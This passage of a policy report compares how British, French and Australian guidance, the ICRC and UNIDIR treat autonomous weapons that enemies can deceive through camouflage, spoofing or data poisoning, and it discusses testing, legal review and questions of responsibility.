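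The British rules are firmer than the US directive about systems already in service. If a system behaves "outside the acceptable bounds", the ministry must take it out of use until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level. If a programme had set a lower limit of 90 per cent for the share the drone found, it would have a clear reason to withdraw the drone once camouflage had spread and that share had dropped to 57.5 per cent. Under the US directive, a new enemy countermeasure does not by itself reopen an approval.

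### Duties to assess and duties to perform

JSP 936 does not set a common scale of dependability, but it requires programmes to define performance targets for the AI in its operating context. They must then show that the AI meets those targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. This process therefore creates a performance standard that a weapon can fail to meet. The value of the result depends on the target, and the drone's target of 90 per cent did not cover civilian lorries.

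The ministry suggests that when AI replaces an existing method, the programme can set the level by requiring the AI to be "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning no worse overall than the method it replaces. If soldiers watching a video feed find half of all camouflaged trucks, a model that finds only a fifth is clearly worse at that task. However, the word "globally" seems to allow gains elsewhere to compensate, so the model might still pass if it finds more trucks in plain view.

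Drones that perform as well as soldiers on average could still be more dangerous, because identical drones share their errors to a degree that, Scharre argues, soldiers do not. A comparison with people would have to include the worst case under deception as well as the average.

Process duties, such as a duty to keep analysing threats, have an advantage against an enemy who adapts because they cover new tactics that a fixed pass mark for camouflage nets would not. The ministry argues that AI techniques vary too much for detailed rules on assurance to be possible or appropriate. It also accepts that AI will sometimes be too risky, and that staff must not adopt it in those cases.

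The value of a process duty depends on whoever carries it out. Under JSP 936, risk owners judge whether the evidence is adequate, and they may work for the organisation that wants the weapon. Even for large projects, JSP 936 recommends but does not require an independent mechanism for ethics assurance. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a research paper that found eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including evidence management and human-AI interaction.

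Process and performance duties work best in sequence. A process duty requires a team to look for new deceptions, and a performance duty sets in advance which result will stop the weapon. JSP 936 includes the process duty but leaves most of the performance duty to each programme.

### The French line between two kinds of weapon

France starts from the weapon's design rather than its error rate. The Comité d'éthique de la défense is an independent ethics committee that advises the armed forces ministry. Its 2021 opinion, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*, distinguishes weapons in which automation performs minor functions from those in which it performs critical, decision-making ones. The committee sees machines that make decisions and take over command functions as the break with the past.

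The committee recommended that France renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, known by the French abbreviation SALA. SD Québec (2021) lists the committee's four reasons: such weapons would break the chain of command, violate a constitutional principle that armed force must remain freely at the state's disposal, offer no assurance of compliance with international humanitarian law, and be contrary to military ethics.

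The refusal does not cover SALIA, which are lethal weapons that incorporate some autonomy but let a person retake control as a last resort. The committee expected other states to field autonomous weapons fairly soon and terrorist groups to try.

None of the four grounds mentions hacking or deception, but two of them could cover these risks. A hacker who takes over a weapon has broken the chain of command and deprived the state of control over part of its force. A SALIA could be hacked too, so this does not explain why France should accept one class and refuse the other. Deception fits better under the third ground, since nobody can give much assurance that a weapon will spare civilians if an enemy can make a bus look like a military truck. Better testing might in time answer that objection, but not the other three, which would apply even to a weapon that no enemy could fool.

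According to ActuIA, the French armed forces ministry condemned fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that can change their rules for lethal force beyond the framework originally set. A drone that mistakes a decoy for a tank is applying its existing rules to false information, so the mistake does not bring it under this definition, however often it happens.

The French definition may even restrict one defence against deception. When the enemy changes its camouflage, a drone could in principle learn from each failure and change by itself which objects it treats as targets. If the drone's changes went beyond the original framework, it would belong to the class that France condemns. Developers can still retrain the model between missions and have commanders approve the new version, but this takes longer and gives the enemy time to change the camouflage again.

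The French ministry created a dedicated military AI agency, AMIAD, on 1 May 2024 to secure national control of the technology. The minister then asked the Comité d’éthique de la défense for a broader opinion on AI, which sets out nine principles and twelve recommendations for the armed forces. The first principle commits France to using force only within international law, which again puts legality ahead of technical reliability.

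### The Australian checklist and risk matrix

DST Group, the science and technology agency of Australia's Department of Defence, published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021. The report grew out of a single workshop and does not represent the views of the Australian government. Australian Defence Magazine's *Ethical AI report released from DST Group* attributes 20 topics to the workshop, of which the closest to manipulation are resilience, supply chain, test and evaluation, and "misuse and risks".

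The organisers developed three tools from the discussion. A checklist prompts developers to consider ethical questions, and a risk matrix describes each risk they identify and its proposed treatment. For larger programmes, DST Group adds a formal legal, ethical and assurance plan, which the contractor writes if the assessed ethical risk is above a certain threshold.

The drone's developer could enter "fails to recognise camouflaged vehicles" in the matrix and propose retraining as the treatment. A colleague might add a second row for civilian lorries under tarpaulins. The matrix would usefully show a manager both risks, but the developer's entry would be complete whether or not the retraining worked. Similarly, crossing the threshold for the formal plan leads to more documentation, not to a refusal.

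The method's legal force was uncertain from the start. The Department of Defence was still reviewing the checklist internally when the report appeared, according to iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI*. A later report, DST Group's *Case Study*, applied the method to an imagined tactical command-and-control system. This is a reasonable way to practise identifying risks early, but an imagined system can't be tested to measure how often a decoy would deceive it.

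Australia presented a wider approach, called a "system of control", at the Geneva talks in 2019. On this view, human control comes from a series of legal, technical and command checks that begin before the weapon exists and continue through its use, so it does not depend on one person at the moment of attack. The approach fits how armed forces work and gives people several chances to prevent an error.

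As with classifiers in a shared NATO network, how well the checks protect against deception depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three checks each catch 80 per cent of wrong targets. If they are independent, 1 in 125 wrong targets gets through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If all three rely on the same camera and its images are misleading, a wrong target that passes the first check will probably pass the others too, and up to 1 in 5 gets through. A commander who counts the checks without asking where each gets its information will overestimate the protection.

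### The three countries and the five questions

| Question | Britain: JSP 936 | France: the line between SALA and SALIA | Australia: the DST Group method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which interference? | Misleading inputs and data poisoning, without a list of specific tricks | None named in the four grounds | Broad topics such as resilience and misuse |
| Which measure? | Each programme chooses | Whether the weapon can change its own rules for lethal force | Each project describes its own risks |
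| What level? | Each programme sets a target to match the risk | A complete bar on one class | A risk threshold that triggers a plan |
| Which test? | Edge cases and conditions outside the design, with no number of trials | An examination of the design | A checklist and a risk matrix |
| Who checks, and what follows a failure? | Risk owners and officials, who must withdraw a system that leaves its acceptable bounds | The state, which renounces the weapon | Project teams, which propose a treatment |

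Of the three, only the French guidance draws a line between permitted and prohibited weapons that can exclude a weapon before anyone writes a further target or standard. Deception also affects this guidance least, because it can permit a weapon that is fooled by every decoy.

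## The Red Cross argument from unpredictability

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions, would exclude any autonomous weapon whose effects its user cannot foresee, whereas France excludes one class of weapon because of its design. The ICRC has no power over governments, but since 2021 it has urged them to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its papers contain a fuller legal argument for human control than the British or French guidance.

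### From the rules on attack to a ban

The fullest version of the argument is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), first published in October 2025. It starts from three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

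1. These rules bind people, who must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that judgment to a machine.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. A strike begins when sensor data match a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle.
3. At activation, the user must therefore make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and period of its operation.
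4. A user who cannot understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects cannot do this, and using such a weapon is "tantamount to blind firing".
5. A treaty should therefore ban unpredictable weapons, which are likely to include some that rely on machine learning.
6. Strict limits on the remaining weapons would reduce the possible outcomes to a range that a person can assess.

The limits in the last step cover targets, time, area, the number of engagements and the setting. The weapon could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. A person would have to be able to supervise it and switch it off "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon would have to be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

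Lawyers dispute the third step because they disagree about when an attack begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, the last point at which a person has to make a decision. Someone who thinks it begins with the strike could argue that later checks, including the weapon's own, count towards compliance. The ICRC answers that technical features do not by themselves satisfy the duty of precaution.

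### Predictable and reliable weapons

An earlier ICRC paper, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), followed a 2018 meeting with engineers and other specialists. It defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as knowledge of what the system will do in particular circumstances. A landmine may be reliable, exploding every time something heavy enough presses on it, and anyone can understand how it works. But its effects are unpredictable, because the person who lays it does not know whether a soldier or a child will step on it.

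A more reliable weapon can also be less predictable. Suppose drone A wrongly attacks 5 in 100 civilian lorries, but only ones covered with tarpaulins, and drone B wrongly attacks 1 in 100, with no pattern that anyone can find. Drone B is more reliable, but a commander who knows about the tarpaulins can keep drone A away from roads that covered lorries use, and it will then attack no civilian lorries. The commander has no similar way to lower the risk with drone B. An enemy can remove drone A's advantage by putting covered civilian lorries on roads where the commander does not expect them.

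### Where the ICRC mentions deception

The ICRC discusses deception at some length in its 2019 paper, writing that "adversarial tricking or spoofing amplifies the core problems of predictability and reliability". It expected the problem to be far worse in war, where the enemy would constantly be trying to deceive the system. One of its examples is a 3-D printed turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle, a physical case of the more dangerous error, mistaking a harmless object for a weapon. But "amplifies" implies that the core problems exist without an enemy. In its conclusions, the ICRC lists inherent unpredictability, lack of explainability and bias as the risks of AI, but not spoofing.

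Two years later, the ICRC (2021) said little about deception in its formal position and background paper. It recommended the ban on unpredictable weapons, the ban on targeting people and the limits on everything else without mentioning spoofing or adversarial images. It named jamming and hacking as threats to the radio links of remotely controlled drones, and these threats give armed forces a reason to want autonomous ones. It also noted that a hacker might make a remotely controlled weapon fire by itself.

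The ICRC then suggested wording for a treaty in its 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*.

In its 2025 paper, the ICRC gives deception a more specific role. It lists hacking, spoofing and deceptive countermeasures among the reasons why autonomous weapons are "inherently less reliable" in war than in peacetime. It also says that, to avoid an indiscriminate attack, a user must understand the risk of tampering, "e.g. adversarial attack", and "the system's reaction to possible deception". The ICRC compares this with guided bombs, whose users already need to know how satellite or laser guidance responds to false signals and smoke.

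The rule the ICRC proposes at the end of the same paper is narrower. It requires users to understand the weapon's sensors, target profile and potential effects, "including any risk of error or malfunction", but does not mention tampering or deception. A government could read "malfunction" broadly enough to include them, as the US directive does with "failure", or it could argue that a classifier that labels a decoy as a tank is working as its developers built it and has not malfunctioned.

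In August 2026, before the last session of the Geneva expert talks, the ICRC (2026) urged governments to keep the draft definition of autonomous weapons as the basis for later rules. According to a summary on its website (2026), the ICRC also recommended adding the ban on targeting people and the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Neither addition depends on the enemy's ability to deceive a weapon.

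### If no enemy could fool the weapon

Most of the argument would still apply to a drone whose sensors nobody could deceive. An army may requisition a civilian lorry to carry troops in the morning and return it by noon. The lorry looks the same throughout but is a lawful target for only part of the day, and the drone's user cannot know at launch which lorry the drone will find or when. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may also move much like one about to fire.

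The moral objection would also remain. The ICRC argued in 2021 that people have moral agency and machines do not, regardless of the machine's "sophistication". A person can recognise the dignity of the person they are targeting and can decline to use force even when the law allows it. The ICRC considers this concern most acute for weapons that target people, so it is a weaker reason to restrict a system that shoots down missiles.

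Deception matters most to the fifth step, the ban on unpredictable machine learning. The ICRC argues that if nobody can explain how a weapon reaches its output, its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective. This argument is most persuasive for software that keeps learning after launch. It is weaker for a classifier frozen after training, because testers can count its errors without knowing what caused them. The ICRC's own example of a landmine shows that someone can understand how a weapon works without being able to foresee its effects.

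Using the frozen classifier is harder to justify when an enemy may try to fool it. Even if it has a good record on ordinary images, nobody can predict which of an opponent's designs will fool it if nobody can explain its decisions. The ICRC could have relied on this point much more than it does.

Some legal scholars draw on adversarial experiments. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue that meaningful human control over AI weapons requires dealing with whatever can disrupt their behaviour, and they cite these experiments as evidence that such systems are especially fragile. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay for the European Society of International Law, uses such tests to question whether an attacker who removes human supervision can still be taking all feasible precautions.

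### Lawful tricks and unlawful ones

The law of war permits most deception, which is a difficulty for any legal argument based on it. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Customary law also permits them for countries outside the protocol. The protocol does forbid perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting trust in the law's protection, for instance by pretending to be a civilian.

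| Deception | Likely effect on the weapon | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Striped paint on a military truck | Misses the truck | Yes, as camouflage |
| Dummy tank in an empty field | Wastes a munition | Yes, as a decoy |
| Dummy tank beside occupied houses | Endangers the residents | Doubtful, because defenders must take feasible precautions to protect civilians |
| False signal intended to make a drone attack a bus | Attacks civilians | No |
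| Red cross emblem on an ammunition truck | Holds fire | No, as misuse of a protected emblem |

A newer problem arises if a tank crew uses an adversarial pattern that makes a drone label the tank as a school bus. The pattern gives the drone a false sign of civilian status, although any person would still see a tank. Perfidy involves inviting an enemy's trust, and lawyers could argue either way about whether software can trust. If the crew uses the pattern only to hide, the ban on perfidy would not apply, because the crew has not used it to kill, injure or capture anyone.

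A weapon cannot be unlawful just because an enemy can fool it. Lawful decoys fool soldiers too, so such a rule would also ban artillery and rifles. The ICRC's own standards are less demanding. Users must account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes, and a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if it cannot comply with the law in its normal or expected use. Normal use in war includes facing enemy deception, though a particular trick may be new.

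Under the most plausible reading, then, a weapon is legally unpredictable if its user cannot foresee the limits of what it will do when deceived. A radar-seeking missile fired over an empty stretch of sea may be deceived into hitting a floating decoy transmitter, but it would pass the test because its user can foresee that as the worst likely result. A weapon that uses an image classifier over a town would fail if deception could make it strike and its user had no idea which cars, buses or roofs might set off the strike.

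### Responsibility for an error the enemy caused

The ICRC left accountability out of its 2025 paper, so responsibility has to be worked out from the general law. An enemy who hacks a drone and steers it into a bus has carried out the attack and is responsible for it. If the enemy only sets out a decoy and the drone hits a family car nearby, the side that launched the drone still has its own duties towards civilians, because under the Additional Protocol one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations.

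However, under the law, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander who could not reasonably have foreseen a new trick has probably committed no crime. Civilians may then have died with nobody legally to blame, unless the trick itself was unlawful. The same can happen when an enemy deceives a pilot, so keeping a person in control does not remove this gap in legal responsibility.

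The ICRC's approach would require users to know how a weapon reacts to spoofing, so a commander who never asked could not use surprise as an excuse. The ICRC would treat the launch as an indiscriminate attack if the commander did not know what besides enemy vehicles could trigger a strike. The ICRC also pointed out in 2021 that investigators need an explanation afterwards. They can ask a pilot what was on the screen, but they may be unable to find out why an opaque classifier selected a particular car.

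The ICRC also wants a new legal review whenever a change to a weapon alters its function or effects. Retraining a classifier on striped trucks could therefore require a new review, but a new enemy trick would not if nobody had altered the weapon. The US directive has the same gap. The user would still have a duty to assess each attack, and that duty would matter more as the review became out of date.

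### Replies from governments and military lawyers

The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* accepts the first step of the ICRC's argument, that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons and not on weapons. But it concludes that existing law does not specifically prohibit autonomy in weapons, and that autonomy may help forces apply the law. The ICRC agrees that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. It wants a treaty largely because governments disagree about what that law requires.

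Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, made a more specific objection in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He argued that critics confuse unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons. Even a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier could lawfully be used against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. On this view, vulnerability to deception is a reason to choose carefully where a weapon is used, but it seldom justifies a ban.

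The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the ICRC's limits would still allow attacks on tanks in an empty desert if the user could predict the weapon's effects. They differ over weapons whose effects the user cannot predict, and over whether commanders need fixed limits or can judge each case. Deception is some reason to prefer fixed limits, because a commander who has been misled about the battlefield will also misjudge whether it is suitable for the weapon.

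Supporters of autonomous weapons also claim that machines will follow the law better than people do. The ICRC rejects this comparison because, in its view, people use the weapon in both cases, and the difference is whether they have selected the targets. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't show which approach harms fewer civilians.

The duty of precautions makes that question a legal one. The ICRC argues that an attacker may have to use another available weapon if it would let a person intervene to reduce civilian harm. Suppose decoys are likely to make an autonomous drone attack more civilian vehicles than the operator of a remotely controlled drone would. If the remotely controlled drone is available, the attacker may be legally required to use it. This is the most direct argument from deception to human control, but it depends on the operator making fewer such mistakes. In 2019 the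 ICRC expected checks against live video to help only "to a certain extent", noting that adversarial images may fool people too.

### Could anyone measure "sufficiently predictable"?

The proposed ban covers weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The 2025 paper adds that users must be able to predict those effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, a difficulty the ICRC recognised in 2019. If the software in a self-driving car labels an object as "94% pedestrian", is that good enough, or must the figure be 99.9 per cent? Testers cannot try every input, or even know what share of the possible inputs they have tried.

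Testers can still measure predictability in part by checking the user's forecasts as well as the weapon's errors. They could describe a scene to a commander, ask which kinds of object the weapon might attack, and then run the trial while a hostile team tries to deceive the weapon. A strike on anything outside the forecast would count as a failure. The forecast would also have to include only lawful targets, because a forecast of "a vehicle" would be correct even if the weapon hit a civilian one. Showing that surprises occur in fewer than 1 in 100 trials would take 299 trials without a surprise, the same number needed to show that limit for wrong engagements.

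The ICRC's limits on area and scale are easier to check, and they work even when the forecast is wrong. Suppose an area has 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and a drone examines every vehicle within its search radius.

| Search radius | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected wrong attacks if 1 in 100 is misidentified | If a deception raises this to 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 157 | 1.6 | 15.7 |
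| 1 km | 6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

Cutting the radius to a fifth reduces the expected harm by a factor of 25, whatever the error rate. A drone that carries one munition can attack only once, however clever the enemy is. Fuel and warhead count set limits that a false signal cannot change, unlike a boundary that exists only in software.

The ICRC names hacking, spoofing, adversarial attacks and countermeasures in its analysis, but only error and malfunction in its proposed rule. It judges a weapon by how well the user can foresee its effects, but defines the required level no more precisely than "sufficiently" or "reasonable". It does not specify a test of how a weapon performs under attack, though in 2021 it welcomed international technical standards on testing as a complement to a treaty.

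Other parts of the proposal set limits that a weapon could clearly violate, with no need to calculate an error rate. They would prohibit an autonomous drone that targets people, attacks requisitioned lorries or operates in a town full of civilians, even if no enemy could deceive it. For now, each government reviews the legality of its own weapons, and the ICRC's additional limits will bind governments only if they adopt them in a treaty.

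## UNIDIR's research on data failures and hostile data

The ICRC wants to ban weapons whose effects their users cannot foresee. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied one technical reason these effects are hard to foresee, which is that a weapon in war receives different data from the data its developers used. UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva and funded by voluntary donations. Its reports inform governments but do not bind them, and they do not represent the UN's official views.

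UNIDIR's main report on the subject is Arthur Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021). Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft sponsored the work, and the institute presented it to diplomats at a side event at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

### Four kinds of data problem

According to Holland Michel, an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data for which developers built and tested it. A companion summary, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), lists the most common ways data fall short. Each can happen by accident or through enemy action. The illustrative examples here involve a drone that looks for trucks.

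| Problem | By accident | By enemy action |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | A building hides half of a truck | Jamming cuts off the drone's position signal |
| Low-quality data | Fog blurs the picture | A laser dazzles the camera |
| Incorrect or false data | A faulty sensor gives the wrong distance | A false signal gives the wrong position |
| Discrepancy between development and use | A drone trained on desert pictures flies over snow | Crews paint their trucks unlike any in the training pictures |

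Spoofing and data poisoning are both forms of false data, but poisoning acts earlier. An older UNIDIR primer, Lydia Kostopoulos's *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, divides the life of data into creation, collection, organisation and use. Spoofing a drone in flight affects only the last stage, and the drone may recover once the false signal stops, whereas a poisoned model stays wrong until somebody finds the bad data and retrains the model.

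A truck painted with stripes is a less obvious case, because the camera's picture of it is sharp, complete and accurate. The only problem is that the picture does not resemble the model's training images, so a filter that rejects blurred or missing data would let it through.

The categories also overlap. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an algorithm identified the apple as an iPod. Because the label was false but the camera recorded it correctly, one investigator might file the error under false data and another under discrepancy. A count of failures by category would therefore depend partly on who classified them.

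Accidents alone can produce the more dangerous kind of error. In October 2020, according to Popular Science, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated an algorithm that was supposed to distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets.

### Why failures are certain but hard to predict

Holland Michel argues that the battlefield will always be more varied than the limited data developers use to build and verify a system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that testers may need more data than they can feasibly collect. Some failures will therefore get past the tests. Holland Michel called the ways autonomous systems fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" in a 2021 UNIDIR press release.

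A hypothetical drone shows how those last two adjectives can both be true. Suppose that any of 200 unusual conditions makes it attack the wrong vehicle, and that each condition occurs independently on 1 mission in 10,000. About 2 per cent of missions will then include a wrong attack. If testers fly 299 realistic missions, they can expect to meet about 6 of the 200 conditions. Fixing those 6 leaves 194, and the drone still attacks the wrong vehicle on about 19 missions in every 1,000. The testers can estimate the overall rate of wrong attacks reasonably well, but they cannot list the causes.

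If tests had shown that the drone's camera confuses trees with people, soldiers would know to watch for that error. Popular Science contrasts this with an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, an error that never came up in testing. The soldiers would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

Holland Michel called autonomous systems "unique" in this respect, a stronger claim than his argument needs. Ordinary software and human crews also fail in ways that nobody foresaw. The stronger point is that a classifier may have very many weak spots, most of which look unremarkable to a person.

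The argument has an awkward legal consequence that Spazian and colleagues call the "known unknowns" paradox. If the review of a weapon gave an armed force no specific reason to expect a certain data failure, the force had no duty to prepare for it, and it would be unreasonable to hold its members responsible for the harm it caused. But autonomous systems are known to fail, and this may itself be a reason to expect some kind of harm.

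If applied carelessly, the excuse would benefit forces that test very little, since they would have few specific reasons to expect trouble. UNIDIR's version is narrower and covers only failures that went undetected because of the limits of testing. It would not excuse a drone programme that ignored striped paint after the photographs of June 2026.

### Accidental shift and hostile data

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes "data drift", where the data used to train and test a model no longer reflect the situation in which it operates. Drift can occur simply because a long war changes the landscape. The paper also mentions new military uniforms, which can make it harder for a model to recognise combatants. An army might change its uniforms for winter or to confuse enemy drones, and the images would look the same in both cases.

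Grouping accidents and attacks together makes sense for diagnosis. When a drone starts failing to detect trucks, its owner seldom knows at first whether the cause is dust, new terrain, paint or corrupted training data. An investigator working from a single list of data problems is more likely to check all of them. Developers also find it harder to blame the enemy for failures caused by poor training.

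The estimate of risk, however, no longer holds if an enemy exploits one of the 194 remaining conditions. Suppose one of them is a certain pattern of reflective tape, which the drone meets by chance once in 10,000 missions. An enemy who captures a drone and discovers the weakness can put the tape on abandoned lorries, so that the drone meets it on half of its missions. The drone then attacks the wrong vehicle on about 510 missions in 1,000 instead of 19. The earlier figure was sound for accidents, because weather and traffic produce these conditions only by chance.

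Remedies differ as well:

- More pictures of fog help a model to cope with fog, and next year's fog will be much the same. More pictures of stripes help until the enemy changes the paint.
- More data from a poisoned source can make the model worse. The remedy is to trace where the data came from.
- A thermal camera may see a truck that the ordinary camera misses in haze. An enemy who knows about the thermal camera can heat the decoy.

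*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes between changed conditions and inputs "crafted to confuse" the system in its account of robustness. Test plans need to make the same distinction. A ministry that responds to "data issues" by paying for better data will address most accidental data failures but only some deliberate deception.

### Synthetic data as remedy and source of error

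When data are scarce, developers can use a computer to generate synthetic data. In *Is synthetic data the key to unlocking automated war*, Atherton (2019) explained that the military is interested because the sensors of army vehicles have to cope with sudden dust, flashes and explosions, which developers could model in a laboratory. UNIDIR's primer on the subject, *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023), cites Holland Michel's report.

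Synthetic data can fill gaps in a training set. A developer with only a few photographs of trucks under camouflage nets can generate thousands more, vary the light and the angle, and include patterns that no enemy has used yet. This helps against drift and any deception the developer can imagine.

The same pictures can create a new discrepancy. If the software draws every net with a sharper shadow than a real net casts, the model may learn to look for the shadow. If a model finds 98 per cent of 4,000 synthetic trucks in a test but only half of 40 real ones, its combined score is 97.5 per cent, which almost completely hides the failure on real trucks. Testers therefore need to report the score on real pictures separately. Woo and Lee's misleading simulation is a measured example of this danger.

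An enemy could also tamper with the software that generates the pictures, poisoning thousands of them at once. The developer might then use the same software to produce the test.

### Whether a person would catch the error

UNIDIR's work strongly supports Scharre's first premise, that an enemy can fool the weapon, but gives much less support to his third, that a person would notice or at least limit the damage. Holland Michel described to Popular Science a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that, because of spoofing or bad data, reports that an area probably contains few civilians. The soldiers who act on the report "wouldn't necessarily know that it was faulty", and in a fast-moving situation they might have no time to check. A 2016 UNIDIR paper had already suggested that teams of people and machines would not be enough by themselves to prevent unintended harm, according to a UNIDIR publication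 list (2021).

An earlier study, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), examined two qualities that an operator would need in the machine, predictability and understandability. A system is understandable if people can follow why it acts as it does. Holland Michel asked how predictable and understandable a system should be for a given use, and how anyone could assure this. Spazian and colleagues drew on the study to conclude that neither quality is static or "universally measurable", because both depend on the user and the surroundings as well as the machine. For example, an engineer may be able to predict what a drone will do over an empty desert, while a newly trained soldier cannot predict what the same drone will do over a town.

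UNIDIR therefore does not treat human control as a substitute for robustness. According to Spazian and colleagues, people can exercise control only if the system is sufficiently predictable and understandable and the risk of unintended effects has been reduced. The US directive seems to rest on similar reasoning, but UNIDIR's researchers state it openly. They also warn that safeguards such as backup systems can backfire by making a weapon more complicated or encouraging its operator to trust it too much.

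### What exercises and interviews can establish

None of these reports measured how often deception defeats a weapon. *Known Unknowns* and *The Black Box, Unlocked* are analyses, which can explain how a failure happens and what its legal consequences would be. UNIDIR's other work relies mainly on expert judgment.

The largest project was a series of regional tabletop exercises in which 198 experts from 75 countries discussed the effects of giving machines autonomy at various steps of targeting. UNIDIR held the exercises between September 2020 and June 2021, and Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021) reported the results in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They found that the right type and level of human control depends on several things, including the system, the environment and the adversary. This is the closest UNIDIR comes to basing human control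 on what an enemy might do, but it leaves open whether a more deceptive enemy calls for closer supervision or for a different weapon.

UNIDIR also concluded from the exercises that systems that carry out every step of a mission autonomously were "in all likelihood" not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. "Every step" must mean more than finding and attacking a target, since the Harpy could already do that. The conclusion is useful as a record of informed opinion in 2021, but it provides little evidence about what is feasible in 2026.

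For *AI and International Security*, Puscas (2023) interviewed seven experts and consulted outside reviewers. Interviews are useful for finding risks that a single author would miss, but they cannot establish a failure rate, however many experts are interviewed.

UNIDIR's recent work has moved towards military AI in general. *AI in the Military Domain* (July 2025) warned that poor-quality, unavailable or biased data could lead to unpredictable results and violations of international law. UNIDIR repeated the warning to governments in a UN submission that year. Its web page *Artificial intelligence and autonomy* (2026) lists two relevant reports. One, from February, covers five regional consultations and looks at assurance and incident response. The other, from June, covers the state of the technology debate, including data and assurance. Both are based on what participants said at meetings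 in 2025, so they can show where governments and specialists agree, but not whether a particular method of assurance works.

### Which recommendations could become a test

UNIDIR's most concrete advice concerns the legal review a government carries out before it uses a new weapon. Spazian and colleagues set out what this review would have to do for an autonomous weapon. They also see a possible place for limited autonomy in certain tasks under certain conditions. A government could turn most of this into requirements that a weapon might fail to meet, if it added the missing details.

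| UNIDIR's advice | What a government would have to add |
|---|---|
| Check that training and testing closely match the place of use | A list of conditions and a minimum score for each, on data the developer has not seen |
| Identify what could make the system fail, including "adversarial data threats" | A hostile team with a set budget, and a maximum rate of wrong engagements |
| Evaluate whether people could reliably anticipate or respond to problems | Trials that deceive the weapon while an operator supervises it, and a minimum share of wrong attacks stopped |
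| Keep autonomy to certain tasks and conditions | Limits on area, time and targets |
| Revise the review if a learning system changes | A rule on which changes count |

The operator trials would be especially valuable because they would directly test Scharre's third premise. A limit on use can fail if it depends on the weapon's own data. Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a weapon restricted to attacking other machines. If its information about a building is incomplete, it may attack the people inside.

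Of the five questions, UNIDIR is most helpful on interference, because its categories show how hostile data can enter at every stage, though they do not specify which attacks a weapon must withstand. On the measure, Spazian and colleagues want reviewers to validate reliability, and *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, a summary of the 2020 study, recommends standardised metrics and testing regimes, among other things. Neither establishes what level a system must reach. UNIDIR's press release on the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), acknowledged that it was unclear how anyone could measure and enforce such thresholds.

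In 2021, Spazian and colleagues judged existing testing techniques inadequate for finding an autonomous system's vulnerabilities, estimating their likelihood or showing that operators could respond. The US manual has since required hidden test data and attacks on the model, which partly addresses the first problem. Each government still does its own checking, usually in secret and by its own methods, and UNIDIR has no power to inspect or stop a weapon.

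UNIDIR can give governments common scenarios to work from. In June 2026 it published realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, with legal questions for each. Governments could add the same decoy or false signal to a scenario, agree on what counts as a wrong engagement, and compare their results without sharing their models.

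## The Geneva talks from the 2019 principles to the 2026 elements

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four morning workshops in Geneva from 31 August to 3 September 2026 at which UNIDIR presented its scenarios to diplomats. The diplomats had come to finish a text on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons its members consider indiscriminate or excessively injurious. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can keep a word out of the text.

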